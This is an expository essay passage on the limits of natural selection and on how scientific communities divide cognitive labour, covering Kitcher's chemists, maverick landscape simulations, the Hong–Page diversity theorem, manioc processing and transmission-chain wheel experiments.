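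They concluded that the trait was rare only because of the experimental conditions. They also said that no new genetic information had evolved, because the bacteria had only increased the activity of genes they already had. Blount and colleagues regard this kind of reuse as the usual way evolutionary novelties arise. Nine years later, Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, still contested the interpretation and observed that no further citrate users had appeared in Lenski's flasks.

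The findings in this dispute are compatible, as the title of The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* suggests. In the replays, bacteria from later dates were more likely to evolve the trait, so their history mattered. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues changed the conditions, bacteria without that history evolved the trait in weeks, so the history was not indispensable. *E. coli* therefore does not always need tens of thousands of generations to evolve the ability to eat citrate, but the earlier mutations may still have made a difference in Lenski's flasks.

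Both laboratories relied on undirected mutation to propose candidates, but the results depended heavily on the conditions that selected among them. A cell that could use citrate only weakly gained almost nothing in Lenski's flasks, while in Idaho it could divide as its neighbours starved. The Idaho conditions were a product of human foresight. The experimenters knew which trait they wanted and roughly which genes it required, and they predicted what kind of scarcity would favour it.

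The trait is also modest. The cell already had a transporter and the machinery for digesting citrate, so it needed only better access to this food. The experiment shows in detail how selection can build on an accident, but it is little help in estimating how long anything as complicated as an eye should take to evolve.

### How much a population can learn in a generation

Selection puts information into a population's genes only through differences in who survives and reproduces. If each pair of animals has four young and the environment has room for only two, selection can at most pick the better half, and that choice provides one bit of information.

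The geneticist Motoo Kimura turned this kind of reasoning into an estimate in 1961. If a favourable variant starts with a share *p* of the population and spreads until every member has it, the gain in information is log₂(1/*p*) bits. J. B. S. Haldane had shown in 1957 that this spread also requires deaths, or fewer offspring among members without the variant. In the simplest case, the total is about ln(1/*p*) times the size of the population, and it hardly depends on whether selection is weak and slow or strong and quick. A variant that starts as one in a million therefore adds about 20 bits and requires deaths equal to nearly fourteen times the population, spread over the generations.

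Dividing the information gained by the deaths required gives 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits for deaths equal to one whole population. Kimura estimated from theory that a species can lose about a fifth of its population to this selection in each generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, a species would have gained on the order of 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the beginning of the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal groups appeared. He assumed that each gene replacement requires its own separate deaths.

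Sex can relax that assumption, because a single death can remove many bad variants at once. The physicist David MacKay showed how much difference this makes with a simple model in his 2003 textbook on information theory. Each organism has a genome of *G* bits, each bit is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If parents mix their genes, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits, or roughly 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits.

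The difference comes from how much offspring vary. In an asexual line that is already fairly good, most mutations do harm, and a child seldom beats its parent by more than a bit or so. Mixing two genomes is like tossing a coin at every place where the parents differ, so the children's scores spread by about √*G* around their parents' average. Half of the children score above that average, and selection keeps those.

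MacKay's model makes two assumptions that favour evolution. Each bit helps or harms regardless of the others, and the less fit half of the population always dies. But in Lenski's flasks the citrate mutation was worth little without the earlier ones, and in nature an animal with excellent genes may still drown in a flood. The figure for sexual populations is therefore best read as what selection can do in favourable conditions.

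Neither Kimura's rate nor MacKay's grows in proportion to the size of the population. A billion bacteria make a billion trials in a generation, yet in MacKay's model the survivors together gain only about one bit, because one cell cannot learn from the way another died. Engineers who study a collapsed bridge, by contrast, can learn why it fell and change every later design. At Kimura's rate, selection would need a hundred generations to gain the 29 bits that Yudkowsky needed to make one equation in 4 billion a serious candidate, even if it had some way to obtain them.

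### What selection can and cannot learn

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of which problems natural selection can and cannot solve efficiently. In his model, an organism contains a rule that determines how it responds to its circumstances, for example which protein it makes when certain chemicals are present. Each set of circumstances has a best response, and the organism's performance is how often its rule gives that response across the circumstances it meets. Mutations make small changes to the rule, and selection favours those that noticeably improve performance.

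Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if selection can get close to the best rule in it from any starting point with limited resources. The population size, the number of experiences and the number of generations must all stay within some fixed power of the number of relevant circumstances. They can't, for example, double each time another chemical is added.

Rules that require several things at once are one class that passes when all combinations of circumstances are equally likely, because at each stage some small change brings an immediate reward. Suppose the best rule is to make the protein only when chemicals A and B are both present. An organism that always makes it is right 25% of the time. If a mutation makes it wait for A, it is right 75% of the time, and if another makes it wait for B as well, it is always right. Later mutations can also correct mistakes. An organism that waits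 for A, B and an irrelevant chemical C is right 87.5% of the time, so it gains by dropping C.

Parity rules fail the same test. Under a parity rule, an organism responds when an odd number of chemicals from a certain list are present. Suppose the right list is A and B. An organism that uses A, B and C is one change away from the right list, but it is right only when C is absent, which is half the time. Any other wrong list, such as A alone, is also right half the time. Selection therefore can't favor one wrong list over another, and a mutation has to produce the exact list by chance. With 50 chemicals, there are about a thousand trillion possible lists.

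A learner who sees individual cases together with their right answers can solve the parity problem quickly. Each case gives an equation about which chemicals are on the list, and somewhat more than 50 cases are usually enough to solve for the list with ordinary algebra. Valiant's organism may live through the same cases, but selection acts only on its average success. Valiant proved that everything selection can learn in his sense can also be learned from examples, but parity can be learned from examples and not by selection. In 2008, Vitaly Feldman showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner could master if it could ask only how closely a guess agrees with the right answer overall.

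These are theorems about a model, and nobody knows how much of biology resembles parity. The positive result for rules such as "A and B" also depends on every combination of circumstances being equally common. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated Valiant's model on six classes of rules, including these, and say that the theory remains largely untested by experiment. Still, the model explains why the number of trials is a poor guide to what selection will find, which depends on whether a partly right answer does measurably better than a wrong one.

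### What evolution proves

Eyes and wings show that complex design does not always require a planner. But designing without one may still take far more time and many more failures, and evolution had billions of years, enormous populations and no deadline. A research laboratory has none of these, and it would not want to lose most of a generation each time it learned something.

Some of evolution's successes are also weaker evidence than others of what selection can do reliably. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that any intelligent beings looking back on their history will find that evolution produced them, even if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a trillion. So the existence of human minds, which search for ways to achieve their own goals, is very weak evidence of how easily selection can produce such minds. Eyes are better evidence. Octopuses and vertebrates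 evolved eyes with lenses separately, so at least on Earth, selection did not need a unique stroke of luck to produce them.

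## When does a scientific community find what its members would miss?

Unlike the bacteria in Lenski's flasks, scientists can see what their colleagues are trying and choose something else. A community can gain a lot when its members try different approaches, but they often have good reasons to choose the same one. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, because calculations seemed to show that this would require impossibly large forces. A few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) argues that geology was better off for having this minority, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

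### Ten chemists and two methods

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model-building could have worked, so they still haven't found the structure.

Suppose ten chemists are trying to find a structure, and each can either use X-rays or build models. The chance that X-rays can work at all is 0.7, and the chance that models can is 0.4. When a method can work, each chemist who uses it has an even chance of succeeding. If *n* chemists use X-rays, the chance that at least one finds the structure is therefore 0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and if *n* build models, it is 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). A chemist on her own would choose X-rays, which give her a 35% chance instead of 20%.

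If all ten use X-rays, the community's chance is 69.9%. The tenth chemist adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to this, because nine others would almost certainly have found the structure if X-rays could reveal it. If she builds models instead, she raises the community's chance by six points. When the two methods succeed or fail independently, with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is

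1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

With six chemists on X-rays and four on models, *p*₁ is 0.689 and *p*₂ is 0.375, so the community succeeds 80.6% of the time, the highest rate for any split.

Kitcher himself assumed that at most one method could succeed, which makes the algebra easier. If returns diminish as they do here, he found that dividing the community is best when

ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) < *kN*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ now stand for the chances that each method can work at all, *N* is the number of scientists and *k* measures how quickly a method responds to extra workers. Division therefore makes sense when there are many scientists, when a few workers are enough to exhaust most of a method's promise, or when the methods are about equally promising.

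### How a prize can divide the work

Four of the chemists can end up building models without anyone ordering them to. Kitcher imagines a second community whose members care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. Because the methods in our example are independent, both could succeed, and we also assume that in that case each group is equally likely to have finished first.

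| Chemists on X-rays and models | Chance that the community succeeds | Prize chance for each X-ray chemist | Prize chance for each model-builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 69.9% | 7.0% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 75.9% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 78.8% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| 7 and 3 | 80.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| 6 and 4 | 80.6% | 9.3% | 6.1% |

When everyone uses X-rays, a chemist who switches to building models raises her chance of winning the prize from 7.0% to 13.0%. Others also gain by switching, until three chemists are building models. A fourth would lower her own chance from 8.2% to 6.1%, so the switching stops there. The community's chance of success is then ten percentage points higher than when everyone used X-rays, and half a point lower than under the best split, although none of its members was trying to help the community.

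Real science has a custom much like this prize. The *priority rule* gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way of directing effort to where it does society the most good. He argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first, as with the structure of a molecule. In the example, the reward has to be scarce because if every chemist whose method worked received a full prize, nobody would leave X-rays, which work about 70% of the time, for models, which never work more than 40% of the time.

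However, the prize does not always lead scientists to divide themselves among methods. Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people are working on them. A single chemist who left X-rays for such a method would gain nothing, so all ten might stay with X-rays even though four who moved together would do well. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because a director who changes her mind takes her students with her. He therefore sees some value in letting a few people control the work of others.

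Racing for credit also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, model scientists who decide how long to work on a project when someone else might publish first. In their model, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do them worst. They found this pattern in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, points out that the case for the priority rule assumes that findings will hold up when others repeat them. The rule gives scientists little reason to check, because repeating a discovery earns almost no credit. Kitcher's chemists do not face this problem, because he assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer.

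A community may also abandon an approach too early because of one misleading result. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. Singer and Garzino Demo credit small groups of dissenters with preserving the bacterial explanation until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced strong evidence for it in 1984. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has shown in simulations that sparse communication can also preserve rival hypotheses, because fewer people learn of a misleading result before others have tested the alternative.

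### Exploring an unknown landscape

The chemists in Kitcher's model know how promising each method is and how many colleagues are using it. Kitcher defends this as a simplification of the rough judgements that scientists make. Ryan Muldoon and the philosopher Michael Weisberg have criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models. They wanted a model in which scientists discover which approaches are promising only by trying them. Weisberg describes his work on the subject in *Division of Cognitive Labor*.

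In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented a research topic as a *landscape*, a grid of 101 by 101 squares with two hills on a plain. Each square is a research approach, which combines questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. Simulated scientists start at random places on the plain and can detect only what is close to them.

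Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving around:

- *Controls* ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises, turn back if it falls, and occasionally set off in a new direction on level ground.
- *Followers* look for a neighbouring square that somebody has already visited and that is higher than their own.
- *Mavericks* prefer neighbouring squares that nobody has visited.

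Mavericks seemed to be far better than the others. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, while 200 followers did so in only 12%. Four hundred followers explored 17% of the two hills, and adding ten mavericks raised the community's total to 28%. Adding ten mavericks to only 100 followers produced a smaller improvement, so Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks had stimulated the followers to explore. They suggested that the best community might contain many followers and a few mavericks, since original research is probably more expensive.

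Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the computer code and found mistakes in two of the rules. Controls on the plain should have been walking but stood still 98% of the time. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher, but the program also let them move to visited squares of the same height. A follower alone on the plain would take one step and then return to the square it had just left, because its own visit counted. It then moved back and forth between the two squares for the rest of the run.

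| Ten scientists of one kind | Runs that found both peaks, 2009 | Average rounds, 2009 | Runs that found both peaks, 2015 | Average rounds, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks' advantage over controls disappeared. Mavericks also did worse than Weisberg and Muldoon had reported, although the mistakes Alexander and colleagues identified were in the other two rules. In larger communities of 100, mavericks still explored more of the hills in 500 rounds than followers did (37% compared with 23%), but controls explored 74%.

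Mavericks also no longer appeared to stimulate followers. Alexander and colleagues measured each group's exploration separately and found that 100 followers covered 23% of the hills without mavericks and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed community explored more in total only because it had 50 more scientists. In the original simulations, mavericks had helped followers by offsetting a programming error that held the followers back.

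Alexander and colleagues also distinguished between scientists working on different things and scientists using different rules to choose what to work on. Kitcher's chemists all reason in the same way, yet they spread themselves over two methods. Alexander and colleagues simulated a "swarm" whose members all follow the same rule, which is to steer away from anyone nearby. A hundred of them explored 99% of the hills in 500 rounds. This is not quite a fair comparison, because swarm members keep moving when the other simulated scientists would stop at a peak, and swarm members occasionally receive a hint about the direction of the nearest peak. Still, the result shows that scientists can avoid duplicating one another's work without having different temperaments.

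Weisberg and Muldoon's broader idea has held up better than their simulations. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built another landscape model in which some scientists look for approaches unlike anyone else's and others stay close to existing work. She found that a mixture of the two could outperform either alone, as long as scientists could move beyond the approaches immediately next to their own. Scientists who can take only small steps are slow to reach new approaches, and their colleagues cannot easily join them there. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the landscape model and found that diversity and learning from others help only when the problem is hard enough.

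The value of learning from others also depends on whether a discovery helps people whose work differs from the discoverer's. A thinner deck, for example, may improve a suspension bridge but ruin one that stands on wooden posts. Alexander and colleagues studied this by giving each simulated scientist a list of beliefs and making the value of each belief depend on several of the others. They compared scientists who worked alone with scientists who copied any change that had helped a colleague. When the dependencies followed no pattern, copying made almost no difference. With 96 beliefs that each depended on eight others, lone scientists ended with an average score of 0.68 and copiers with 0.70. When beliefs scored higher the more neighbouring beliefs agreed with them, copiers took about 250 rounds to reach a score similar to the one lone scientists reached in nearly 1,000. A community therefore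 needs to know something about its problem to judge how much its members should imitate each other, and it may not know this when the problem is new.

### Can diversity beat ability?

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a randomly chosen group can solve a problem better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. Singer and Garzino Demo use this claim in their case for diverse teams of AI agents.

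Hong and Page (2004) simulated a ring of 2,000 solutions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12, such as 3, 7 and 10. From its current place it tries each step in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps helps. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. Groups of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, while randomly chosen groups of ten reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

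Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, there is some group size at which a random group from a large enough pool of solvers almost certainly outperforms an equally large group of the individually best. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many solutions and types of solver, that a single solution is best, and that a single type of solver has the highest average score. It also assumes that a solver never finishes with a worse solution than the one it started from. And it assumes that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, but that some solver in the pool can improve on any solution except the best.

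A small example shows how the theorem works. Suppose there are four bridge designs, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a large pool of engineers, half specializing in steel and half in timber. A steel specialist can turn either of the two worst designs into the best one, but cannot improve the design worth 3. A timber specialist can improve only that design. If they start from a random design, steel specialists average 3.75 points and timber specialists 2.75.

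The three best engineers are all steel specialists, and together they still average 3.75 because none of them can improve a design another has left. Randomly chosen engineers do better only if the group is large enough, even though this example was built to suit the theorem. Random groups of three include both kinds of engineer three-quarters of the time and then always reach the best design, so they average about 3.81. Random pairs average only about 3.63 because half of them contain two engineers of the same kind.

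In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is almost trivial once its assumptions are clear. In a large enough pool, the "best" group consists of copies of a single solver, while a large enough random group contains every type. She also pointed out that the original statement needed a further condition to rule out ties, since a solver might otherwise swap one solution for another of the same value and get no closer to the best one. She argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness, not of diversity. Programmers have long used randomness to stop a search from getting stuck.

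Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity was the better explanation. Choosing members at random helps because it usually produces a group with a wide range of step sizes, but someone could also choose such a group on purpose. In the engineers example, a manager who always picked one steel and one timber specialist would get the best design every time, with no randomness and only two people. Singer's reply answers Thompson's criticism of the simulation but not her point about the theorem, which compares a group that has every needed skill with a group that has only one solver's skills.

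Patrick Grim, Singer and several colleagues questioned what "ability" meant in the simulation. Because Hong and Page gave each solution a random value, the values of neighbouring solutions were unrelated, and a solver who did well on one ring had no particular advantage on another. Its high score was mostly due to luck rather than expertise. When the researchers gave nearby solutions similar values, some solvers did well on many rings, and groups of the best solvers often beat random groups.

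A cancer laboratory's research problems are more like a smooth ring than a random one in at least one respect, because what its researchers learned from the last drug usually helps with the next. When training doesn't help with a problem, the best-qualified people have little advantage, so it makes sense to gather many different approaches. Most research problems probably lie in between, and a research manager would have to judge how well past success on similar problems predicts success on a new one.

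### What happens in real contests

Some companies publish problems that their own laboratories have not solved and offer prizes for solutions. In 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani examined 166 such problems from the contest website InnoCentive. The contests had involved more than 12,000 scientists, and outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or about 30%. The companies judged the submissions without knowing who had written them, so a solver's reputation could not help.

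Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the scientists how far each problem was from their own field and compared winners with other entrants. Scientists from more distant fields were more likely to win. Women also did better than men. The researchers attributed this to women's position outside the scientific establishment, which may have given them different perspectives.

This is good evidence that outsiders sometimes see what specialists miss, but the scientists chose which problems to attempt. A physicist may submit an answer to a biology problem because she recognised something familiar in it, while thousands of other physicists read it and move on. The study therefore does not show that a company would benefit from giving its biology problems to randomly chosen physicists. Publicising a problem widely works partly because people can judge for themselves whether they have anything to offer.

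Adding entrants also has a drawback, because people may not try as hard when they have more rivals. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Lakhani measured both effects in a 2011 study of 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve set problems. They treated problems that drew on several areas of knowledge as more uncertain than those that drew on only one, because it was less clear in advance which approach would work.

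Adding competitors reduced effort and so lowered average performance, but it also made an exceptional solution more likely. Additional entrants made the best result worse on the more predictable problems, where the loss of effort mattered more, and improved it on the more uncertain ones, where the chance of an exceptional solution mattered more. Competitors were also less discouraged by the number of rivals when the problem was more uncertain.

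When a larger field reduces effort, whether it produces a better winner depends on how much scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten entrants will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty will be 1.87. Suppose that doubling the field from ten to twenty lowers every entrant's score by two points because they try less hard. The larger field then produces a better winner only if 0.33 standard deviations is more than two points, so the standard deviation must be above about six points. If everyone would write nearly the same program, adding ten people lowers the best score by reducing effort.

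### How good does each member have to be?

Suppose each of the ten chemists had only a 5% chance of succeeding with a workable method, instead of an even chance. If all ten worked on X-rays, they would find the structure 28.1% of the time, compared with 24.6% for a six–four split. The best plan is for everyone to use the more promising method, because ten weak chemists are too few to exhaust it. This agrees with Kitcher's condition, since weaker workers mean a smaller *k*. A larger community could make up for the weakness, but it would take about 135 of these chemists to give the X-ray method the same chance that the original ten gave it.

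The models also assume that people can tell a good result from a bad one. Kitcher's chemists recognise the right structure when they see it, a scientist on Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape always measures the height of her square correctly, and Hong and Page's solvers never mistake a worse solution for a better one. The contests similarly relied on companies to judge the submissions and tests to score the programs. Alexander and colleagues mention that if someone visits a peak, misjudges it and publishes a disappointing report, mavericks will avoid the peak because it is no longer new, and the community may not find it again for a very long time.

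Hong and Page's theorem also depends on the solvers' ability to generate solutions. Its random group succeeds because, wherever the others get stuck, somebody in the pool can find an improvement. If both kinds of engineer had overlooked the same flaw in the design worth 3 points, no group of them would have improved it, however large or varied. Nobody may yet have learned to see such a flaw, and on a hard new problem there is no way to check beforehand that the pool includes someone who can. The solvers do not need to understand why a step works, because in the models they move whenever the next solution has a higher value.

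## Can a group solve a problem that none of its members understands?

Some anthropologists think people developed much of their technology the way Hong and Page's solvers improve a solution, without needing to know why each step works. Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve, argues that people survive in deserts and on sea ice mostly by copying earlier generations' practices, often without knowing what those practices are for. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, criticise the "myth of the heroic brain", the idea that innovation comes from the power of individual minds.

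If Henrich is right, a group can have good methods that none of its members fully understands. The claim that members need no internal search at all goes much further. Mutations arise without internal search, but people may need some to come up with new ideas.

### How to eat a poisonous root

Cultural evolution, as Henrich describes it, needs variation, copying and selection. Families prepare food in slightly different ways. Children and newcomers prefer to learn from people who are successful or respected, so the habits of healthy families spread. A learner usually can't tell which habits keep the family healthy, so it is safest to copy them all. Useful steps can spread even though nobody has connected them with health, and some useless steps spread too.

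Henrich's best-known example is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough cyanide would remain to damage the nerves and thyroid over many years. Henrich imagines a cook who leaves out the slow steps. Her food tastes fine and nobody falls ill at first, so she concludes that the steps were pointless. A cook who copied the whole procedure without question would have avoided the long-term harm.

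Chemists can measure how much cyanide the procedure removes, so there is good evidence that it works. The evidence for how people arrived at it is much weaker, because nobody recorded its invention and Henrich's cook is a thought experiment. People who grow bitter manioc generally know that it is poisonous when raw, so they understand the procedure's overall purpose, even if they cannot say what each step contributes.

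Something close to the thought experiment happened in the 1980s in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A better road to the capital had made manioc profitable to sell, and some villagers began soaking the roots for one day instead of three. Researchers linked the change to outbreaks of konzo, a disease that paralyses the legs. This supports Henrich's point that people can drop an essential step without noticing the danger in time. But we cannot tell from this whether the first people to soak manioc for three days were copying a lucky accident or testing an idea.

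The case also illustrates the objection in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* that copying works only while the situation stays the same. A villager who knew that soaking removes a slow poison would have had a reason to refuse the traders, but one who knew only that people soak manioc for three days had to guess what would happen if she stopped after one day.

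### Five students and a wheel

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested in the laboratory whether a design could improve while people's understanding of it stayed the same. They built a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, for 20,736 (12⁴) possible arrangements. Students in Lille, France, tried to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible.

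The wheel's speed depended on its *moment of inertia*, or resistance to changes in its spin, and on the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily. The wheel also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the front, because the weights then help turn it as they fall. These requirements conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia. One good compromise is to keep every weight near the axle except the top one.

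The researchers organised 70 students into 14 chains of five. In each of five trials, a student chose the weights' positions on a computer, an experimenter set them on the real wheel, and the student saw how fast it went. Everyone after the first in a chain could also see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The students never met, but each earned money for her own wheels and the next student's, so she had a reason to leave good arrangements behind.

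On their final trial, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains achieved a little over 70% of the improvement still available after the first student.

After her trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47. The later students built much faster wheels but were no better at predicting which would be fast.

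Derex and his colleagues ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote a short theory for the next student, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The theories made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels and little difference to the students' understanding. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Fifteen received a theory about inertia only, 17 received one about the centre of mass only, and 18 received an irrelevant one.

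Inheriting an incomplete theory narrowed the students' search and helped them understand one principle at the expense of the other. Students who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass, probably because they had rarely seen an unbalanced wheel run. Students who inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same pattern.

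### Did the test measure understanding?

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and his colleagues describe a possible flaw in the test. Students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", but "no difference" was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen "no difference" for about a third of the questions, whatever they knew. This would have lowered scores throughout the chain and made any improvement harder to detect.

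The Lyon group built its own wheel, wrote two new tests without the "no difference" option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reported that this time understanding improved along with the wheels. The group concluded that people draw on *technical reasoning*, an ability to reason about physical objects that does not depend on learning from others.

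The result weakens the claim that understanding does not improve along the chain, but it does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. Students later in a chain start with better wheels and may learn something from watching them. People who used the wheel also understood it better than the control group did, so some of the understanding came from the trials.

In a second study, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues gave participants partial or degraded information from the previous person. The wheels still improved, understanding rose, and the designs became more alike over the generations, although the gaps should have held the chains back if people were only copying. The researchers inferred that participants had used reasoning to reconstruct what was missing. However, every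 chain also got feedback from the same physical wheel, and the same arrangements were fast for everyone, so people who learned only by trying things would tend to converge too.

A third research group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, Sweden, for *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They divided the participants into 18 chains under three conditions. Some wrote theories as in Lille, some also had to explain their reasoning aloud, and some passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. The wheels improved in every condition, and the differences between conditions had no clear effect.

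The Gothenburg group measured understanding in two ways and got conflicting results. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's own wheels. But marks for the written theories, which were scored out of four, rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because people had to compare wheels after they had practised building them.

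Their own measure also has a weakness. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read the previous person's theory, so later theories might have been better partly because people copied what they read. All three laboratories found that chains of people can improve a wheel, but whether they found that understanding also improved depended largely on how they tested it.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks researchers first need to say more precisely what they mean by understanding. Her paper *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* discusses Osiurak's attempt to separate technical reasoning, which concerns hidden things such as forces, from associative learning, which links observable events. She finds it unclear whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about tools. She also criticises Henrich's side for leaving out what goes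 on in people's heads when they copy.

### Bows and their makers

Most evidence from outside the laboratory is historical, but some people still depend on tools that their communities refined over many generations. The Hadza of Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves. A bow maker has to balance many things. For example, a stiffer bow can shoot an arrow faster but is harder to draw.

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled Hadza bow makers for *The Role of Causal Knowledge in the Evolution of Traditional Technology* (2021). They compared the makers' beliefs about trade-offs in bow design with the results of experiments and engineering research. The makers understood only some of the mechanics.

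Hadza boys start imitating their elders' bow making as young as three and keep improving. Space War's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports that researchers who interviewed hunters found no evidence that older hunters knew more about the mechanics than younger ones, or that those who knew more made better bows. Hunters seem to get better at making bows without gaining much of the knowledge the interviews measured.

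An interview may miss knowledge that a craftsman uses but cannot put into words. Someone who feels a stave bend unevenly and shaves the stiff side is acting on a prediction, even if he cannot answer a question about stiffness. The men also understood part of how a bow works. Boyd himself says that the bow can evolve with only partial causal understanding, which is a weaker claim than saying it can evolve with none.

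### How a rare idea survives

When a few people in a group find an excellent method, the group can lose it before others learn it. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied this with 3,450 people online in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022). Each participant had to sort six pictures into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. If the two were in the wrong order, they swapped places. Participants earned more if they used fewer comparisons.

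Most people who invented an identifiable method arrived at one of two that computer scientists already knew. *Selection sort* compares the first place with each later one, then the second place with each later one, and so on, which always takes 15 comparisons. *Gnome sort* compares neighbours, and each result determines the next comparison. If a pair swaps, the person follows the moved picture towards the front until it stops swapping, then returns to where they left off.

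Suppose the pictures start in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5. Gnome sort swaps the first pair, leaves the next three pairs alone and swaps the last pair. It then compares the picture that just moved back with its new neighbour and finishes after six comparisons. It needs at least five comparisons and averages about 11 when the starting order is random. But people using it have to keep track of where they were, and they found it harder to describe and learn.

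Of the 150 people in the first generation, who worked alone, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. Eleven more generations followed, in 20 populations of 15 people each. Everyone in these generations could see a sample of eight people from the previous generation and learn from up to three of them. Learners in only half the populations could see these people's scores when choosing whom to learn from.

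| | Average score in the last four generations | Most common method by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learners could see scores | 0.51 | Gnome sort, in 8 of 10 populations |
| Learners could not see scores | 0.43 | Selection sort, in 9 of 10 populations |

The first generation had averaged 0.33. In a follow-up, participants who worked alone for 52 trials, the same number that four generations had in total, still did worse than people who could choose their teachers by score. So the extra practice accumulated over the generations does not fully explain the advantage.

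A rough calculation shows why seeing the scores mattered. Suppose two of the 15 people in a generation use gnome sort. A sample of eight misses both of them with probability (7/15) × (6/14) = 0.2, so 80% of learners have at least one gnome sorter to learn from, and the scores help them recognise who it is. Learners who pick three teachers blindly get a gnome sorter 37% of the time. In the experiment, about 35% of people who learned from a high performer became one. If gnome sort passes on at that rate, its share grows from 13% to about 28% in one generation when learners can see scores, and stays at about 13% when they can't. In a population of 15, a method whose share isn't growing can easily die out by chance, like the single thick-leaved plant in the meadow.

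Selection across people took a method that only a few people had invented alone and made it the most common one. Later generations did better on average, but the best method was already present in the first generation. Someone who uses gnome sort can also hold the whole procedure in her head, even though she may not be able to prove that it works.

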